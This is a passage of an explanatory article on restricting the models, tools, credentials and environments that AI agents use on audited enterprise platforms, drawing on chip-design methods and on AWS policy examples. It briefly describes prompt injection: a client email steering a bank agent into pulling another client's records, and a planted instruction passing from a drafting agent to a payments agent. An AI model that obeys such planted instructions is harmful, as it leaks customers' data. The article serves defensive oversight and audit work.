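# Constraining which AI models and tools run on an audited deployment platform

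## What is restricted, and why a platform does the restricting

Many organisations now run their AI systems on one shared internal platform instead of letting every team assemble its own. The platform offers certain models, actions those models can trigger and data they can reach, and its software blocks everything else. These restrictions are meant to leave few enough combinations for someone to examine. A platform counts as audited once an examiner has checked its controls against stated claims. Electronics engineers use a comparable method called platform-based design, in which they build only from a library of parts whose properties they already know.

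### The parts of a deployed AI system

The central part of the system is a model, a program trained on data that takes in text and produces more text. Engineers call it a learned component because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules people wrote. Developers release models in versions, and two versions sold under the same name can answer the same question differently.

A model's output has no effect until other software reads it and acts on it. That software, often called the harness, also sends the model its input. An agent is a model run in a loop with a harness. The model outputs a request to call a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. LangChain, a company that publishes an open-source harness, lists the tool-calling loop and state management (tracking progress through a long task) among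 the harness's jobs. The harness also holds the standing instructions sent with each request, and it is where a developer adds a pause if a person must approve certain steps.

A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, a file write or a payment. Each call uses a credential, the account or key that the database or payment system checks before it responds. The agent and its tools run in an environment, which may be on the company's own servers or a supplier's, and may be an isolated test copy or the live system that real customers use.

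Developers often connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared convention for how an AI application finds and calls them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The official MCP documentation calls the application that the user works with the host. The host creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. The server offers tools, data and ready-made prompts, and can run on the same machine or remotely. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the specification of 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, which shows heavy use but not the number of users.

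The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to add tools, so it is harder to limit how many there are. A client gets the list of tools from the server and can request it again later, so when an operator adds a tool, every connected agent may be able to call it unless something on the client's side filters the list. But because MCP calls share a common format, a platform can check them in one place. Under the July 2026 specification, every call sent over the web carries the tool's name in a header, and a gateway (a checkpoint that all requests pass through) can allow or refuse the call on that basis. In the MCP project's sample request, the header contains the tool name, "search", and the body contains the search term, "otters". A gateway that reads only headers could therefore block a payment tool altogether, but it could not allow or refuse payments by amount.

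### One configuration, and what changes it

A configuration is one combination of model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials and operating environment. The definition follows Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from a group around the non-profit MLCommons. Its lead author is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, a senior US bank regulator. Hsu and colleagues call the combination a deployment identity and add the accountable owner and the time at which the combination was in force. Neither changes what the agent does, but an assessor needs them to know whom to ask and which combination was running at a given time. The identity also includes the catalogues of any MCP servers the agent uses and, where several agents work together, the channels between them, the rules on who may delegate what, and the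 way credentials pass between agents.

Why insist on the whole combination? An ordinary example helps. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), drawing on a Microsoft case study, describes an agent at the American bank BNY. A fund manager in Hong Kong emails in the middle of the New York night about a transfer that has not settled. The agent can read the email, pull the records and draft a reply, and a human manager reviews the draft before it goes out. Suppose an assessor has tested this agent and is content with it, and somebody then changes one thing. (The changes below are hypothetical; BNY has reported none of them.)

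Suppose the supplier ships a new version of the model. The tools and permissions stay the same, but the assessor's evidence consists of drafts that the old version wrote. Testing is needed to find out whether the new version handles settlement dates as carefully.

An engineer might instead edit the surrounding software to remove the manager's review. The model may write the same words, but they now go straight to a client. Hsu and colleagues sort agent actions into twelve classes, graded by how hard they are to undo and how serious their consequences are. This edit moves the agent from drafting for a person, which they rate fully reversible, to external communication, which they rate hard to reverse. Adding a tool that releases payments would take it further, to moving funds, which they rate irreversible.

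A change of credential is easier to miss because the tool's name and code stay the same. Suppose the record lookup used to run under an account that could read only the records of the client who wrote in, and someone replaces it with an account that can read every client's records. The incoming email comes from outside the bank and can contain instructions meant to steer the model. Such an email could extract little through the old account, but through the new one it might pull another client's records into the draft.

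The environment matters for similar reasons, because moving from a test copy to the live system usually changes the credentials too. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent with read-only access in a sealed test environment as "a different risk object" from the same product holding production credentials.

Each of these edits produces a different system to assess, but that doesn't necessarily mean repeating all the tests. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void an earlier assessment, changes that need a partial retest, and changes that have no effect. However, they list how to sort significant changes into full and limited retests among their open research questions. Their scheme is still a proposal, and they say the next step is to try it on real deployments.

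### Separate agents or a shared platform

If each team picks its own model, writes its own surrounding software and arranges its own credentials, an assessor has to learn every agent from scratch. Stripe, the payments company, describes a similar situation. Its staff used an internal no-code tool to build over 4,000 agents for particular workflows. Teams were writing similar prompts of uneven quality, and the company found the growing number of small agents hard to monitor and maintain. Other employees used coding agents for work other than coding, which raised security concerns.

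Stripe's teams already shared a no-code builder, but that was apparently not enough, and the company's next system, the Knowledge AI Platform (Kai), has more shared components. Teams in sales, finance and elsewhere still make their own agents, but these all run on the same harness, in the same kind of sandbox (a sealed-off space for running code), and under the same access control framework. The control plane is the part of such a platform that decides and records which models, tools and permissions each session receives. Stripe uses the term for Agent Studio, where teams build, test and monitor their agents and choose tools for them, but the broader sense used here also includes the access controls.

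One of Stripe's rules shows why the platform, rather than each team, has to do some of this restricting. An employee may be allowed to see the data of two unrelated customers, but nobody may combine the two in a single analysis. A check on the employee's login would allow both requests, since each is legitimate on its own. Only software that tracks the whole session can block the second one. A team could build that check into its own agent, but the next team would have to write it again, and an auditor would have to read both versions.

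These platforms are already large. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 BNY employees build agents on the bank's platform, Eliza, which supports more than 125 live use cases. Those figures come from a customer story by OpenAI (2025), which supplies models to Eliza. By April 2026, BNY was reporting around 220 AI solutions in production and roughly 140 "digital employees", according to PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). Hsu and colleagues also cite more than a thousand skills and tools connected to Kai (a skill is roughly a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task), and say that JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms. Stripe says that 83% of its staff use Kai every week.

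All of these figures come from the companies or their suppliers, and they measure adoption rather than the number of configurations, which is probably high. With a thousand skills and tools on offer, and software that chooses among them during a session, there are far more possible selections than anyone could test. Hsu and colleagues argue that a single assessment of the whole platform would be too broad to bind anything, because the tools are settled session by session and the agents keep changing. They ask instead for a limit on what any session can obtain. A shared platform makes such restrictions possible, but someone still has to impose them.

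### Rules on paper and rules in software

Hsu and colleagues argue that on a platform, actions outside the stated set should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". In their example, a bank's policy gives an agent read-only access, but the agent's credential allows it to write. An assessor who reads only the policy will wrongly conclude that the agent has read-only access. Comparing the policy with the settings will reveal the conflict, and testing the running system will show what the agent can change.

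Instructions to the model are restrictions on paper only. A sentence in the prompt that forbids payments may work nearly always, but it depends on the model complying, and the model's behaviour is what is in doubt. If the agent has no payment tool, or the payment system rejects its credential, no money moves through that route whatever the model outputs. Software can enforce only part of a human review. It can hold the BNY reply until a manager clicks a button, but it cannot guarantee that the manager reads the draft. Hsu and colleagues would judge the review by the approval logs, which record how long managers take and how often they edit or reject drafts.

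Software needs a list to enforce restrictions. With an allowlist, it runs only what is listed; with a blocklist, it runs everything except what is listed. The choice matters for cases nobody thought of. Hsu and colleagues sketch a coding agent that may read code, run tests, draft code, and open or comment on a proposed change; it may not merge the change, deploy it, alter access controls or the build pipeline, or read secrets. Sending a message to a customer is in neither set, so an allowlist would block it and a blocklist would allow it. Their scheme counts a claim as broken once the agent's entitlements reach any class of action outside the permitted set, so the permitted set works as an allowlist. The prohibited set therefore blocks nothing more, but it gives testers a list of actions to try to provoke.

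The choice between a blocklist and an allowlist matters a good deal for tools that arrive through MCP, because a server's operator can add a tool overnight. A blocklist lets the new tool through until someone notices it, whereas an allowlist keeps it out until someone approves it. The drawback of an allowlist is that harmless additions also wait, and somebody has to approve them. Security teams accepted this tradeoff long before agents existed. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends, as ordinary practice, repositories that hold only vetted software packages and cloud access with the minimum required permissions.

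Many organisations will start by approving models. A list of approved models is useful, but it covers only one element of the configuration. Two teams can run the same approved model, one to draft replies for a manager and the other to release payments, and the approval covers both. Hsu and colleagues accept a supplier's test results as evidence about a deployment, but never as a substitute for assessing it. Approval of a configuration is narrower and expires sooner. In their example of an agent that handles payment exceptions, a new model version suspends the assessment until someone retests. BNY appears to use both kinds of approval. OpenAI reports that employees select models inside Eliza's governed environment, and that a release board reviews AI initiatives before they go into production.

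Controls like these are in demand. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that sell security assessments or agent oversight. In any case, a high ranking shows that people want the controls, not how much the controls prove.

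For most of a configuration the proof is fairly direct, because a credential either permits writing or does not, and a tool is either on the list or absent. The model is the exception because it has no specification precise enough to check it against. Even after a platform cuts fifty models to three, nobody can derive how those three will behave on untested inputs. The BNY agent might be unable to move money, open another client's records or send anything without a manager's approval, but its draft could still contain the wrong settlement date, and a tired manager could approve it. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this limit by restricting their claim about platforms to containment and not addressing whether any agent's work is good. This leaves open how much assurance restricting the choices provides when the main component is learned.

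## Reducing the number of configurations

Chip designers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Each generation of chips held more circuitry, so there were more possible designs than anyone could check, and an error found after manufacture was expensive to fix. The designers responded by building from a limited set of parts, which ruled out most of the possible designs.

### Platform-based design

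Keutzer, Malik and colleagues (2000) gave an early statement of the method in *System-Level Design*, arguing that engineers had to reuse existing work at every level of a design. Their co-author Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli of Berkeley later wrote the fullest account of it. His *Quo Vadis, SLD?* (2007) reports that chip makers first used the idea in Nexperia, Philips's platform for digital video.

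In platform-based design, a platform is a library of components that engineers can assemble into a design. Some components compute and others carry data between them. Each entry in the library lists what the component does and how well it performs, such as how long a processor takes to execute an instruction. *Benefits and Challenges for Platform-Based Design* (Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Carloni and colleagues, 2004) adds composition rules, which determine what components may go together. A design that follows the rules is a platform instance. Because the properties of the parts are known, engineers can estimate how an instance will perform before building it.

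Platforms come in layers, and each layer hides the details of the one below. On a personal computer, for example, programmers write for a standard instruction set, standard connections and standard devices such as keyboards, without needing to know how a particular processor works inside. A chip maker can redesign the inside as long as the processor still meets the standard.

Engineers then work from both ends, matching the application's requirements with library components whose properties are known. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli's example is a network of wireless sensors in a factory. A process engineer describes the control program using a few services, such as reading a sensor or sending a command, without choosing a radio protocol. The designers work out from this description how much delay and how many lost messages the program can tolerate. They pick a protocol from the library, check that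 it can stay within those limits on the proposed hardware, and tune it to use as little energy as possible. In the general method, each choice becomes the requirement for the layer below, until only finished components remain.

Chip makers wanted this mainly because of cost. In 2004, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues wrote that a set of masks (the templates for printing a chip's circuits) cost more than two million dollars for the 90-nanometre generation, and a new factory more than two billion. A new microprocessor took more than 500 designers. A design therefore had to be right the first time, and it made sense to sell one chip to many customers who could adapt it with software. The industry had also split up, so one firm might define a product, another design its components and a third manufacture them. These firms needed to agree on the points at which they would hand over the work.

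Car makers had more trouble with integration. They bought subsystems from many suppliers and often discovered late that they did not work together. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli quotes the head of Mercedes's passenger-car division, who in 2003 publicly described blackouts in cockpit and navigation systems and problems with seat heating. Car makers already shared engines and chassis between models, and they and their suppliers set out to standardise electronics and software too, through the AUTOSAR consortium. Software was harder to share because the time a program takes can depend on what else runs on the same processor. A supplier's program might pass every test alone and still miss its deadlines in the car. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli asked who would then be responsible, and thought that even a car maker with an "iron fist" might be unable to guarantee the result.

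Platforms restrict designers' freedom and, in Sangiovanni-Vincentelli's words, "surrender some design potential for lower cost and first-pass success". A chip meant for many products may be too slow or too large for one of them, and the library may not contain the best design for that product. He reports that one industry analyst thought the method suited software inside devices but not chip design. He responds mainly by citing executives at Philips and STMicroelectronics who were pleased with it. Their statements show that large firms adopted the method, but nobody measured what the same firms would have achieved without it.

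### Contracts between components

A library reduces the work of verification only if engineers can infer something about the whole system from what they know about its parts, and often they can't. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) reprint a 2008 survey in which 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in the car industry ran late. They attribute much of the difficulty to designers' unwritten assumptions about neighbouring components.

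Their remedy is to give each component a contract consisting of an assumption, which is what the component needs from its surroundings, and a guarantee, which is what it delivers when the assumption holds. The contract also helps settle whose fault it is if something goes wrong.

A small example with ordinary software, with no AI in it, shows how this works. An invented insurer has a web page for claims. The page sends a list of claim numbers to a lookup program, which returns the records. Let *n* be the number of claims in the request and *t* the time until the reply, in seconds. The lookup program's contract is:

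- Assumption *A*: *n* is at most 1,000.
- Guarantee *G*: the records are correct and *t* is at most 2.

If the page requests 1,500 claims, a slow reply does not break the contract, because the assumption has failed.

Contract theory treats *A* and *G* as sets of behaviours. A behaviour here is one request together with everything that follows from it. A component *M* is also a set, containing every behaviour it can exhibit. It satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee:

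*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

An equivalent condition is *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* means all the behaviours outside *A*. Theorists therefore often replace *G* with *G* ∪ ¬*A* and call the resulting contract saturated. This does not change which components satisfy the contract, as Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin explain in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, but it simplifies the later formulas.

Suppose the insurer buys a new lookup program. Its contract assumes that *n* is at most 5,000, and guarantees correct records with *t* at most 1. The new program accepts every request that the old one accepted, and its guarantee is stronger. Contract theory calls this refinement. For saturated contracts *C*₁ = (*A*₁, *G*₁) and *C*₂ = (*A*₂, *G*₂), *C*₁ refines *C*₂ if

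*A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ and *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂

In words, the new component must work in every situation the old contract covered and produce no outcome the old contract ruled out. The insurer still has to check that the new program satisfies its own contract, but it doesn't have to test the page and the lookup program together again, because the page will receive only replies that the old contract allowed. A program that answered in a tenth of a second but accepted at most 500 claims would do better in a speed test, but it would not refine the old contract, because the page might request 800 claims and the program's contract would then guarantee nothing.

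The page needs a contract too. Say that it assumes nothing, never requests more than 1,000 claims, and puts the records on screen within one second of receiving them. Composition combines the two contracts into one for the whole system. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, give the formula for saturated contracts:

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

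The combined guarantee requires both components to keep their own guarantees. The combined assumption no longer requires the outside world to provide what one component already provides to the other. The lookup program assumes at most 1,000 claims, and the page guarantees that limit, so the combined system assumes nothing. It guarantees correct records on screen within three seconds, or within two seconds with the new lookup program.

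Kastenbaum and colleagues proved the central results with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. If each component satisfies its contract, and the surroundings meet the combined assumption, then the combination satisfies the combined contract. The mathematics is therefore solid, but replacing a component can still cause problems if the contract omits something that other components depend on. Suppose the old lookup program always returned records in date order, and the page's programmers came to depend on this without putting it in the contract. A new program that returns records in any order would break the page, even though it refines the old contract.

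### Applying the method to an AI platform

Applying platform-based design to AI agents is an analogy. No published work appears to do this by name, although some work resembles parts of it.

In the analogy, the library contains approved models, permission levels and tool bundles, which are fixed groups of tools that the platform offers as single items. The harness and the MCP connections carry data between the parts, like the connections on a chip. The control plane enforces the composition rules. It might block a payments bundle from being combined with a model that has passed only drafting tests. Each combination it allows is a platform instance, which here means one configuration of the AI platform. A claims team could describe its job from above (read these records, draft a reply, send nothing), and the platform's engineers could describe each bundle from below (what it reads, what it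 changes, which systems it reaches).

*Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)* (2025) describes a similarly structured software library that builds every agent from four layers (model, memory, storage and tools). But the library is meant to make agents easier to develop, and standard layers do not by themselves limit what a developer puts in them.

Tools fit the analogy best because they are ordinary software. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) recommends that software for agents have explicit contracts covering inputs, outputs, constraints, side effects and failure modes. The insurer's lookup program could become an agent's tool with its contract unchanged. The platform could also reject any call with more than 1,000 claim numbers, so that the lookup program's assumption would hold whatever the model produced.

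Damera and colleagues go further and apply contract theory to a component that a language model writes, the controller that steers a simulated warehouse robot past a worker to a dock. The rest of the robot's software stays fixed, and some of it depends on the controller. For example, the perception software reports people's positions within its stated error only while the robot turns slowly. A prompt that describes only the robot's mission omits this limit, so the model could write a controller that satisfies the prompt but makes the robot unsafe. Tests that replace the perception software with an ideal stand-in would miss the fault, because the stand-in works at any turning speed.

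They therefore calculate the controller's requirement instead of writing it by hand. An operation called the quotient takes the contracts for the whole system and its fixed parts, and gives the least demanding contract for the missing part that still lets the whole system meet its own. For the insurer's page, the calculation would start from the three-second limit and the page's own contract, and would give the lookup program a limit of two seconds. The method suits a model that writes a program, because engineers can test the finished program before using it, but on an agent platform the model itself runs and produces new output for every request.

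The analogy is weakest for the model. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli's libraries may include placeholders for parts that nobody has designed yet, whose entries list requirements instead of known properties. At a lower layer, engineers replace each placeholder with a finished component. A model is a bit like a placeholder that nobody ever replaces, since its entry can list requirements and test results but can't guarantee that the model will meet those requirements.

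This limits how far one assessment can serve for several agents. Hsu and colleagues propose that a platform have its own assessment, covering containment, which the assessment of each agent on it would incorporate by reference. This resembles composition, because the agent's assessor can rely on what the platform guarantees. They also think that shared catalogues of capabilities could make assessments cheaper, but they still want a separate assessment of every deployed combination, because capabilities can interact in ways that change what an agent can do and how it fails. The number of combinations may therefore matter more on an AI platform than on a chip. A chip designer can use contracts to draw conclusions about untested combinations, but this method isn't available for the model's part in an agent's behaviour.

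### Counting an insurer's configurations

Suppose the same invented insurer has 12 models, 40 tools and four permission levels. Each team picks one model, any set of tools and one permission level. Every tool is either in the set or out of it, which gives 2^40 possible sets, or about 1.1 trillion. The number of configurations is

12 × 4 × 2^40 = 48 × 2^40 ≈ 5.3 × 10^13

or about 53 trillion. The insurer then approves three of the models, sorts its tools into five fixed bundles and keeps two of the permission levels. That leaves 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 configurations. Both totals assume that every team uses the same harness and the same environment. If the agents also ran in a separate test environment, both would double.

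| What the insurer restricts | Models | Tool choices | Permission levels | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 2^40 | 4 | about 53 trillion |
| Models and permission levels | 3 | 2^40 | 2 | about 6.6 trillion |
| Tools | 12 | 5 | 4 | 240 |
| All three | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

Almost all of the reduction comes from the bundles. An insurer that carefully approves models but lets teams combine tools freely cuts its total by a factor of eight, which still leaves trillions of configurations. Bundles also slow the growth in configurations. When teams can choose any set of tools, each new tool doubles the total. With bundles, a fourth model adds ten configurations and a sixth bundle adds six. Putting a new tool into an existing bundle adds none, though it changes six configurations that somebody may already have tested.

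The figure of 53 trillion exaggerates the problem, because most sets of tools differ in ways that hardly matter. Adding a calendar to 39 other tools, for example, rarely creates a new danger. If every dangerous combination involved just two tools, such as one that reads medical records and one that sends email, the insurer would have 780 pairs to consider, or 37,440 cases with every model and permission level. If dangerous combinations involved three tools, the 780 pairs would become 9,880 triples. But nobody knows in advance how many tools a harmful sequence needs, especially when an agent can use the output of one tool as the input to the next.

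The count of 30 configurations is far too small as a measure of what the agents might do. A configuration fixes the standing instructions in the harness, but employees type their own requests and claimants write the letters that the agent reads. If the platform keeps notes between sessions, the same configuration can behave differently on Friday than on Monday. Agents with the same configuration can also act in a different order, with one checking the policy before paying a claim and another paying first and checking afterwards. If forty tools are split into five equal bundles, each bundle has eight tools, and an agent that makes ten calls with those eight tools has 8^10 possible sequences, which is more than a billion even before counting the different inputs to each call.

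The platform's designers can limit some of this variation by clearing the agent's memory after each session, capping the number of calls, or blocking the payment tool until the policy check has succeeded. Testers can only sample the variation that remains, but with 30 configurations they can take far more samples of each.

### Fixed bundles, a ceiling or separate platforms

Fixed bundles produce the lowest count, but a low count is of little use unless the bundles are also narrow. A bundle has to serve many tasks, so an agent that needs two of its eight tools also receives the other six. A team that needs tools from two bundles must wait for someone to approve a new one. Merging bundles would end the waiting and reduce the count further. If the insurer merged all five, it would have only six configurations, but every agent would have all 40 tools.

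The insurer could instead let teams combine tools freely under a ceiling, a limit that no session can exceed. This is closer to what Hsu and colleagues ask for, which is a limit on sessions that includes a maximum level of autonomy, along with a record of what every session could do. An examiner then tests a claim about all the sessions at once, and a single counterexample refutes it. The claim that no session can move money is easy to test if sessions have no payment tools or credentials, however teams combine the remaining tools. Keeping medical records inside the company is harder, since an agent may have good reasons both to read the records and to send email. The platform would have to track data through the whole session, as Stripe's does when it stops an employee from combining two customers' data. A ceiling also limits only the damage, and most of the combinations below it will run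 without anyone having tested how well they do their job.

A third possibility is a separate platform for each level of risk. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli expects something similar in electronics, where designs with different requirements may use platforms with different restrictions. The insurer might put reading and drafting on one platform, where teams combine tools under a ceiling, and payments on another with one model, two bundles and one permission level. The payments platform would then have two configurations, and testers could spend most of their time on them. But the insurer would have to maintain and audit two control planes, and someone would have to decide where each task belongs. The separation may also be incomplete, because if a drafting agent summarises a claim and a payments agent acts on the summary, a mistake or a planted instruction can reach the payments platform.

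A smaller insurer could probably get most of the benefit from a single platform, using fixed bundles for payments, customer messages and record changes, and a ceiling for agents that only read and draft. A second platform is easier to justify when the insurer has many payment agents or is unwilling to let one faulty control plane expose both kinds of work.

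## Approving models and enforcing the list

The hypothetical insurer cut its models from twelve to three. Someone has to choose those three based on evidence an examiner can read later, and software has to block the other nine.

### Who asks and who decides

A request usually starts with a team that wants a model for a particular job. Billy Hurley of IT Brew, a trade publication, asked managers and consultants how companies handle requests for new AI tools, and most of their answers apply to models too. The request tends to go straight to an IT administrator in a small business, while in a large one it goes to a manager and then to the IT department. Thiago Ferreira, a consultant, advises companies to publish the list of approved tools beforehand, because most requests end once the employee finds a tool on the list that does the job.

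Hurley's interviewees differ on who should approve models. Dave Shanker of STS Consulting leaves the decision to the chief information officer and gives the security team a veto. Andy Boettcher of the consultancy DoubleTrack would have executives set the rules and an expert in the IT department apply them. Either approach could work on a shared platform, as long as the person who wants a model doesn't also approve it.

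Some organisations require more approvals for riskier uses. The US Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which instructs the department's contracting staff, requires the office that wants an AI system to start an impact assessment and complete it with the department's information and AI officers. If the system's output will be a main basis for decisions about matters such as safety or access to insurance, the chief AI officer must also agree in writing, the cybersecurity staff must approve, and lawyers must review the purchase before the department awards the contract.

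Approval speed matters because staff who expect a long wait may go ahead without permission. Ferreira's rule of thumb is a couple of working days for a low-risk request and two weeks for a full review. A model on a shared platform should probably get a longer review, since the decision applies to every team, but a trial category can make the wait easier. Defra, the British environment department, uses one for a whole service. Its *AWS Bedrock* page marks the service as "Trialling", and a few teams use it in real work while a central team collects evidence on cost and performance.

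### The evidence

Most developers publish a system card or model card, a report on how they trained a model, what risks they found and how it scored on tests. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office memo behind the Energy Department's instruction, requires US agencies to request such a card from anyone selling them a language model. Agencies must also request the developer's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. For some uses, they may ask for more, such as the methods behind the test scores or details of any training done abroad.

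The memo is meant to enforce truthfulness and political neutrality, so it would make a poor security checklist, but Vought's point about middlemen applies to any buyer. A customer who buys through a reseller usually gets less information than one who deals with the developer. If the reseller has added filters, standing instructions or further training, the developer's model card describes a slightly different product from the one the customer will use.

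Even a good model card can't show how well the model will do on the customer's own work. The Department of Energy requires tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness before an AI system goes into operation. The insurer might run each candidate on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows.

The approver also has to read the data terms, which determine where the supplier keeps the customer's data and whether it may train on them. The Department of Energy tells its staff to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without explicit permission. These terms can depend on who runs the model as well as who made it. AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization*, an article by an employee of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek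 may store data from its own apps and service on servers in China, but a customer can run its R1 model inside AWS without sending DeepSeek anything. AWS earns money when customers run R1 there, but the distinction is sound, and an approver could reasonably accept R1 on AWS while rejecting DeepSeek's own service.

An organisation that runs a model itself also needs to know where the weights came from. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can alter them and upload the result under a similar name. The approver should record the publisher's name and the file's hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if any of the numbers change. If a cloud company runs the model, the customer normally has no file to check and needs other evidence to prove that the named model produced the answers.

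### What exactly is approved, and for how long

An approval should name one exact version of a model. An approval for "Claude Sonnet" would cover every model that Anthropic ever sells under that name, including ones that nobody has tested yet. On Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers call models from many developers, one Anthropic model has the full name `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0`, which includes the date 29 September 2025. Fixing an application to one exact version is called pinning.

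Pinning is harder when the supplier's model names carry no date, as with `gemini-3.5-flash` in Google's documentation and OpenAI's `openai.gpt-5.6-luna` on Bedrock. Such a name may always refer to the same model, or the supplier may be free to replace the model behind it. The contract should specify which, since the name alone doesn't show it. The Department of Energy requires vendors to disclose material model updates.

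The list entry should also state the conditions of the approval. The insurer's entry might give the model's full name, the cloud service and regions where it may run, the kinds of work and data it is approved for, the tests it passed, who approved it and when the approval expires.

Organisations often review their AI standards and inventories once a year. Caltech (2026) reviews its standard for language-model services annually or after a major change to a service, and the Department of Energy updates its inventory of AI systems on a similar schedule. A year is a long time for a single model, so an approval should also lapse when something it relied on changes, such as the version, the data terms or the company running the model. A serious incident or the supplier's decision to retire the model is also a good reason for an approval to lapse.

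When an approval lapses, someone has to be able to find the affected teams. The US Census Bureau's *Bedrock Inventory Information* form helps because each team uses it to state its project's stage, whether the project handles sensitive data and which AWS accounts it will use. To stop teams from calling the model, someone also has to change the list that the software enforces, because an expiry date on a form doesn't block calls.

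### Four places to enforce the list

| Control | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity policy | Who is calling, which action they want and which model they named | Models outside the cloud's model service, and calls to other suppliers |
| Deployment policy | Which model and version a team tries to set up | Individual calls, and anything already running |
| Gateway | The whole request, including its text | Calls that go around it |
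| Network rules | Where traffic comes from and where it goes | Traffic on other paths, and usually the name of the model |

A cloud identity policy specifies which actions each account may take. The cloud provider checks each request against the policy and can refuse a model by name without reading the conversation. On AWS, a service control policy (SCP) applies such rules across an organisation's accounts. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an SCP does not affect the management account, which administers the others, or callers from outside the organisation. Any agent running in the management account is therefore exempt from the list.

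A deployment policy can block a model before any software calls it. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a team sets up a model by creating a "deployment" that its software can then call, and the policy can prevent that deployment from being created. Once the deployment exists, the policy doesn't check calls to it.

A gateway can apply one allowlist to every call that passes through it, even when the calls go to several suppliers. Zuplo, which makes such a gateway, describes its filter in *Model Filtering*. An application that requests a model outside the allowlist receives an error that lists the permitted ones. If it names no model, it gets the first one on the list. Without a filter, it can use every model offered by the suppliers assigned to its team.

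Gateways can also change which model handles a request. Microsoft's *Govern Azure platform services (PaaS) for AI* suggests using a gateway to send requests to cheaper endpoints (the addresses that software calls) at busy times. If the cheaper endpoint runs a different model, the configuration has changed even though nobody edited the agent. Zuplo recommends putting the filter before its other controls, so that its backup feature can switch only to models that passed the filter.

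Network rules can stop teams from bypassing the gateway. A firewall can block every machine except the gateway from reaching model suppliers' addresses, but it normally can't see which model a call names because the traffic is encrypted. For more detailed control, AWS offers a private connection to Bedrock with its own policy on callers and models. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* compares this policy with an SCP, which covers the organisation's own accounts whichever path their calls take. The connection's policy covers everyone who uses the connection, including outsiders, but not calls that take another path.

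The insurer could combine these controls by keeping its suppliers' credentials in the gateway, blocking other network routes, and giving the gateway's AWS account a policy that lists the same three models. If an administrator added a fourth model to the gateway by mistake, AWS would refuse calls to it. An attacker who took over the gateway could still misuse the approved models.

### An AWS policy, line by line

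Bedrock customers used to have to enable each model by hand before using it, so the default worked somewhat like an allowlist. On 15 October 2025, AWS made models available by default in its ordinary commercial regions, according to its *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* tells customers who relied on the old Model Access page to use policies instead. Existing policies that block models still work.

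The change also affects licences. Under AWS's *Request access to models*, the first call to another company's model counts as accepting its licence. AWS advises organisations that want to read the terms first to block the model, review the licence and then lift the block. To keep a model out, a customer has to deny calls to it. Denying staff permission to subscribe isn't enough, because Bedrock starts the subscription itself and the first call can still succeed. Deleting the licence agreement isn't enough either, because the next call creates it again.

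The core of an SCP that does this is short. The version below follows the pattern in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock*, with one approved model filled in:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "bedrock:*",
"NotResource": [
  "arn:aws:bedrock:*:*:foundation-model/anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0"
]
```

`Effect` sets what AWS does with a request that matches the other lines, which here is to refuse it. Even an administrator with full rights over a single account can't overrule this refusal.

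`Action` selects the requests the rule covers. The asterisk stands for any text, so `bedrock:*` matches every action whose name begins with `bedrock:`, such as calling a model or starting a batch of calls.

`NotResource` means everything except what follows. Together, the lines tell AWS to refuse every Bedrock action on anything other than the listed items.

The last line is the full address of the approved model. The two asterisks in the middle stand for any region and any account. The insurer would add a line for each of its other two models.

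The policy sets an upper limit on permissions but grants none, so each team still needs an ordinary policy that allows it to call Claude. Bedrock customers often call a model through an inference profile, an address from which Bedrock can pass the request to other regions when one is busy. A profile is a separate item from the model, so the policy blocks any profile that isn't on the list.

A blocklist version would use `Resource` instead of `NotResource` and name the nine rejected models. As with new tools, the blocklist would let a thirteenth model through as soon as Bedrock added it. AWS prefers the allowlist because somebody would have to update a blocklist for each new model. `NotResource` has been available in SCPs only since September 2025 (AWS, 2025).

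Typing errors are also easier to catch in an allowlist, because a mistyped name blocks an approved model and the team that needs it will complain. In a blocklist, the same error leaves a rejected model available, and nobody has a reason to report it.

### The Census Bureau's list

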